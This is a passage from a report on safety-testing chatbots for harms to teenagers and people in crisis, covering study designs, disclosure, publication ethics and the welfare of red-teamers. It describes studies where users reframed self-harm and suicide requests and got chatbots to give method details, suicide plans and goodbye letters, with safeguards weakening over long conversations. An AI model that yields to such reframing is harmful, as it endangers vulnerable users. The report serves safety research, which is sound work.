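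The instructions may themselves be illegal in Britain. Possessing a manual on sexually abusing children is already an offence, and the 2026 Act extends this to instructions for making AI-generated images. The Act also creates an offence of possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, which could cover a saved prompt. This offence had not come into force by late July 2026.

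Coordinated disclosure also works less well here. Mai and colleagues say that no body comparable to the CERT Coordination Center exists for this material, and that some of the businesses involved profit from the abuse. Telling a nudification service that researchers have found a way to detect it would mainly help the service avoid detection.

A researcher can't attach a generated abuse image to a bug report as proof, because sending it may be a further offence. Anyone who produces such an image by accident should stop testing, avoid copying or forwarding it, and get urgent legal advice on reporting it to the police or a hotline.

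A public report can still name the indirect method and give the proportion of test requests the system refused. An authorised body could add whether the system passed a direct test. Naming a model that failed could direct offenders to it, so the name should stay private while the weakness remains. For an open-weight model, that may mean telling only its developer, the sites that host it and the police. Outsiders cannot lawfully repeat a direct test to check the result, so the result's credibility depends heavily on the tester's independence.

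## Testing for harm to minors and people in crisis, and the care of testers

A suicidal teenager may ask a chatbot for a method and get one, or may hint at a plan that the chatbot fails to notice. Researchers cannot ethically measure how often this happens by exposing teenagers in crisis to a chatbot that may fail, so they play the vulnerable person themselves, have an AI model do it, or study past conversations.

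### Four research designs

| Design | What it can show | What it misses | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted personas | Whether different products respond safely to the same words | How a real person would react to each answer | Usually not required if nobody but the researchers takes part |
| Users simulated by a model | How failures vary between kinds of user and build up over a conversation | Anything about real distress that the simulator gets wrong | Not usually required for the simulation; a board may have to consider people who rate it or take part |
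| Accounts registered as teenagers | The product a teenager would get, including its age checks | How real teenagers behave | Usually not required, although a false registration may break the product's terms |
| Donated or public conversations | What real people wrote and how the chatbot answered | People who never share their conversations | Normally required if people are identifiable |

Ethics boards exist to protect the people whom researchers study. In the United States, the federal rules cover living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use, so they don't cover an invented 13-year-old. *SimAI* (2026) presents a simulator of psychiatric patients, but members of the public chatted with it, so the University of Washington reviewed that part of the study. It ruled the work exempt, a category with lighter oversight.

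A study that needs no review can still do harm. A company might alert parents or emergency services to a crisis that a tester invented, testers may find what they read distressing, and the published report may reach someone at risk. A researcher could ask a clinician from outside the team to assess these dangers before testing starts.

### Scripted prompts about suicide and self-harm

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) wrote one series of prompts about self-harm and another about suicide. In each, the user began by asking how to hurt or kill themselves, then gave the request a more innocent purpose. The user never took back the original statement, so a safe chatbot should have continued to refuse. The researchers tried both series on paid and free versions of ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and on Perplexity, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi.

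The self-harm script got past the safeguards of four of the six products. The suicide script got past those of two, the paid ChatGPT and Perplexity, and both gave detailed information about methods. According to the paper's introduction, five products failed at least one test, but its table of results shows four.

These twelve results show that such failures could happen, but not how common they were. A chatbot may answer differently on another try, and the researchers adjusted the wording slightly for some products. They also set no numerical threshold for failure. Claude counts as having failed the self-harm test even though, according to the paper, its answer named no tools or methods and stayed at a high academic level.

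Schoene and Canca told OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic about the results before publication, and received acknowledgements. They withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks and offered full transcripts only to researchers with ethics board approval. However, the paper prints a script for each of the two subjects. It reports no completed fixes, and a version dated September 2025 described them as still in progress.

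Requiring ethics approval keeps casual readers away from the transcripts, but it is an awkward way to decide who should have them. Ethics boards assess risks to research participants, and someone who only wants to read a transcript may have no participants. A safety engineer at a small company may have a good reason to read one but no board to ask.

### Accounts registered as teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each registered to an invented 13-year-old. One persona was depressed and suicidal, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers prepared 20 prompts for each persona, accepted some of the chatbot's offers to continue, and spent up to two hours on each account. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave advice on self-harm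 within two minutes and later wrote a suicide plan and goodbye letters. It sometimes refused at first, but complied when the researchers made a simple claim about the purpose of the request.

The researchers also used the accounts to test the age controls. ChatGPT accepted the date of birth without checking it and did not ask for evidence of parental consent, although OpenAI's terms required that consent for users under 18.

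The report's best-known figure, that 53% of responses were harmful, comes from another test. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets software use the model directly, and labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. One researcher checked another's labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The requests did not go through the teenage accounts, so the figure does not measure how ChatGPT responded to users registered as 13. It also does not measure how often teenagers get dangerous answers, because the researchers chose the prompts to cover dangerous subjects. The prompts varied greatly in seriousness, and included both requests for lethal methods and a question about whether picking at skin slows healing.

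The API gave at least one harmful response to 36 of the 60 prompts, compared with 45 in the account tests. The account holders could keep trying after a refusal, which may explain part of the difference. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also suspected that hidden instructions made the consumer version more compliant. A researcher who tests only the API cannot assume that teenagers see the same answers.

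The group's description of its methods does not mention warning OpenAI. After seeing the report, OpenAI said its work was ongoing, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the recorded interactions, so the public did not have to rely entirely on a group that campaigns for regulation. The report prints all 60 prompts and a complete goodbye letter, after a warning and a list of helplines.

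Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, also tests chatbots through accounts modelled on teenagers. Robbie Torney told the US Senate that these tests covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often responded appropriately to a clear statement of distress in a short exchange. It also found that their safeguards weakened in longer conversations, a decline that a list of separate prompts would miss.

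In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) noted recent improvements in how leading chatbots handled explicit suicide and self-harm content, but still considered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. A later assessment from the same organisation credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" for teenagers but found that it still became less safe in long conversations. Failures on explicit requests are the easiest to demonstrate and perhaps also the easiest to fix. Neither assessment shows that the audits caused the improvements.

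Therapy apps are often no safer than general chatbots, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026). Researchers conducted more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, covering 13 conditions.

### Vulnerable users played by a model

A model can play an invented teenager in thousands of conversations, more than a human tester could manage, and adapt its replies to what the chatbot says. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used a Claude model to play 30 users, one for each combination of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each user spoke to each of nine chatbots three times, for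 a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

Another Claude model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and generally worsened as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models were usually safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Claude models had played the users and scored the answers, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still better than the runner-up's 3.02 in the original test.

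The method can also suggest where to intervene. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies were also less concerning, and the difference was still detectable after five exchanges.

To check the scoring, 27 doctors rated a sample of exchanges. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the model's (0.49) and even less with one another's (0.41). Doctors evidently disagree about what counts as a harmful reply, which limits how precise any score can be.

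*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested chatbots on scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. In some versions the teenager accepted help or a refusal, and in others they declined the help or argued. A model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a standing instruction that told the chatbot it was talking to a teenager and explained how to respond safely.

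The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Without the instruction, failures involving mental health diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager argued with a refusal. A company that tests only a chatbot's first refusal would miss this increase.

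Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so the overall rates overstate how often it failed in individual conversations. In matched conversations without the instruction, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when they declined it. The automated scores were also less reliable for the quality of a reply than for whether a criterion applied. On 58 quality ratings, their agreement with most of the clinicians was 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

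Clinicians judged the simulated teenagers realistic, but no actual teenagers checked them. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated patients with depression to real ones and found that the simulated patients were wordier, less varied and quicker to become positive. A simulated user who cheers up too easily could make a chatbot look safer than it is. The users in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues may have had the opposite effect, because they were told to provoke failures. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how many patients will encounter one.

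### Donated and public conversations

Real conversations can show whether the failures found in simulations also happen to people. They may run for months, whereas the simulated conversations in *SAFE-Teen* stopped after 20 exchanges at most. They can also reveal problems that no clinician thought to write into a scenario.

Donated conversations would be a poor basis for estimating how common harm is. People who believe a chatbot hurt them have a reason to donate their conversations, while those who are most ashamed or unwell may not donate theirs. If someone's condition worsened during the conversations, researchers cannot tell from the text alone whether the chatbot caused it. They could replay the messages to a newer model, but the person would have responded differently to its replies.

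This design needs the most careful ethics review because the messages may identify the user and relatives and friends who never agreed to take part. Researchers normally need the donor's informed consent or, if the donor is a child, a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. This is difficult if the child told the chatbot things they were hiding from the parent. American rules on human subjects cover only living people, so they may not require a review to protect someone who has died when a family donates that person's conversations. Researchers also need a plan for contacting a donor who seems to be in immediate danger.

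Public conversations are easier to obtain, but someone who posted a link to a chat may not have expected researchers to study it. Readers may be able to trace an unusual quotation to the person who wrote it, so paraphrasing is safer.

### Publishing a failure without spreading the method

Publicity is easier to justify for these behavioural flaws, as Transluce's policy calls them, than for a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. Parents can act on a warning immediately by talking to their child or checking the child's account, and public concern may push a company to make changes it has postponed.

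The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its material in unusual detail. Anyone can repeat its prompts, and a goodbye letter addressed to parents conveys the danger more forcefully than a percentage. But a suicidal reader needs no technical skill to use a description of a method, and the description stays in the report after the chatbot is fixed. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that such information is already in research databases, but point out that chatbots make it easier to understand and to adapt to the individual. A report that reprints the answers can have some of the same effect.

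Journalists have faced this problem for much longer. Bodies such as the World Health Organization advise them to avoid sensational headlines, not to describe methods in detail or publish the contents of suicide notes, and to tell readers where to get help. This advice is based on research linking some prominent coverage of suicides to further deaths. Schoene and Canca cite similar guidance from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention as their reason for withholding prompts.

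By this standard, both studies published too much. *Fake Friend* includes helplines, as the guidelines advise, but it also prints a goodbye letter and prompts that name methods. Schoene and Canca's scripts could be reused, and their results mention some of the methods the chatbots discussed. The guidelines were written mainly for reports of deaths, so they do not cover the publication of safety tests, but a named method can affect a vulnerable reader in either kind of report.

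Mock and colleagues come closer to the guidelines. They withheld full scenarios and transcripts because some involved disclosures of abuse or requests for suicide methods, but they published their scoring criteria, instructions, and selected excerpts. Other researchers can apply the criteria to new scenarios but cannot repeat the study exactly.

Researchers can warn families by reporting the product, the date, the age on the account, the kind of harm and the number of failures. They can say that a chatbot supplied a method without naming the method. They can give the developer the exact prompts in confidence, and a journalist or regulator can watch the recordings, as the Associated Press did.

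### What the work does to testers

People who test for these harms have to read distressing material and often help to create it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from content moderation, in which workers mostly review what other people have made. A red-teamer may have to think like an abuser or a white supremacist, or write as someone who wants to die. Actors who played depressed patients for medical trainees have reported similar symptoms in their own lives.

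In interviews with Zhang and colleagues, cited by Pendse and colleagues, red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this distress. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The stress was weaker, but still measurable, when the character communicated only by text.

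This evidence shows that the work can cause distress, but not how many testers suffer lasting harm. The virtual-reality experiment measured stress at the time, and interviews cannot establish how common a problem is. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, although they may have worked on different material and the company was studying its own programme. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described research on red-teamers' mental health as limited, including research on how the risk changes with the severity of the content.

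### Protections for testers and the evidence for them

OpenAI's guidance on external red-teaming recommends informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources. Testers can't give meaningful consent unless they know what kinds of material they will see and can refuse a subject without losing other work. This is especially important for people who have been suicidal or had an eating disorder. Their experience may help them notice failures that others miss, but it may also make the testing more dangerous for them.

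Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their other suggestions from professions with similar strains. A varied caseload reduces the fatigue social workers get from repetitive cases, so managers could rotate red-teamers between subjects. Journalists who handle violent images treat exposure like a dose of radiation, watching for changes in their sleep, mood or drinking and stopping if they notice any. Content moderators make images smaller or turn off the sound. Actors use routines to step out of a role and then discuss it with colleagues. Testers could do the same by keeping a separate computer profile for attacks and meeting after a session.

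Rotating testers reduces each person's exposure but spreads the material among more people. This is undesirable for CSAM, where there are good reasons to keep the number of testers small. Shorter sessions avoid this problem if the total amount of testing also falls. The doctors who rated exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues typically read 16 in 22 minutes, and most did only one session.

Nobody appears to have tested whether these measures prevent harm to red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy, and the closest evidence they cite comes from content moderators. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers offered mental health services. However, moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed than those who didn't. The most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to seek counselling,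 so this doesn't show that counselling fails, but it is a reason to give red-teamers more support than a counsellor's contact details.

Employers can make counselling easier to use. Some moderators feared that a counsellor would report back to the company, and others did not want to burden the counsellor with what they had seen. An independent service whose staff know the work would address both concerns. Confidentiality agreements are also an obstacle because testers who are forbidden to discuss a jailbreak may think they also cannot discuss how it affected them. Companies could state in the agreement that testers may talk about their own distress with a clinician, their family or other testers.

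Some protections for testers could be built into the tests. Practitioners interviewed for *PersonaTeaming* (2026) felt more psychological distance when they worked with a persona in the third person than when they wrote as that person. The paper suggests this as an idea for tool design but has not shown that it protects anyone. Simulated users reduce testers' exposure further, because one model writes the distressing messages and another reads most of the replies. For *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians checked the automated scoring by reviewing 30 conversations, a tiny fraction of the total. But Pendse and colleagues warn that automation may leave people with only the strangest and most disturbing cases, so testers could be worse off even if they read less.

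An employer with enough testers could find out which measures protect them. It could ask testers about sleep, distress and intrusive thoughts before a project, at the end and some months later. It could also introduce shorter sessions or debriefing in some randomly chosen teams before others. The employer should not see individual answers, because testers who fear losing work may then hide their symptoms. Such a study would miss volunteers and hobbyists. They depend on whatever support the organisers of a test provide, and those who attack chatbots alone at home may have none.
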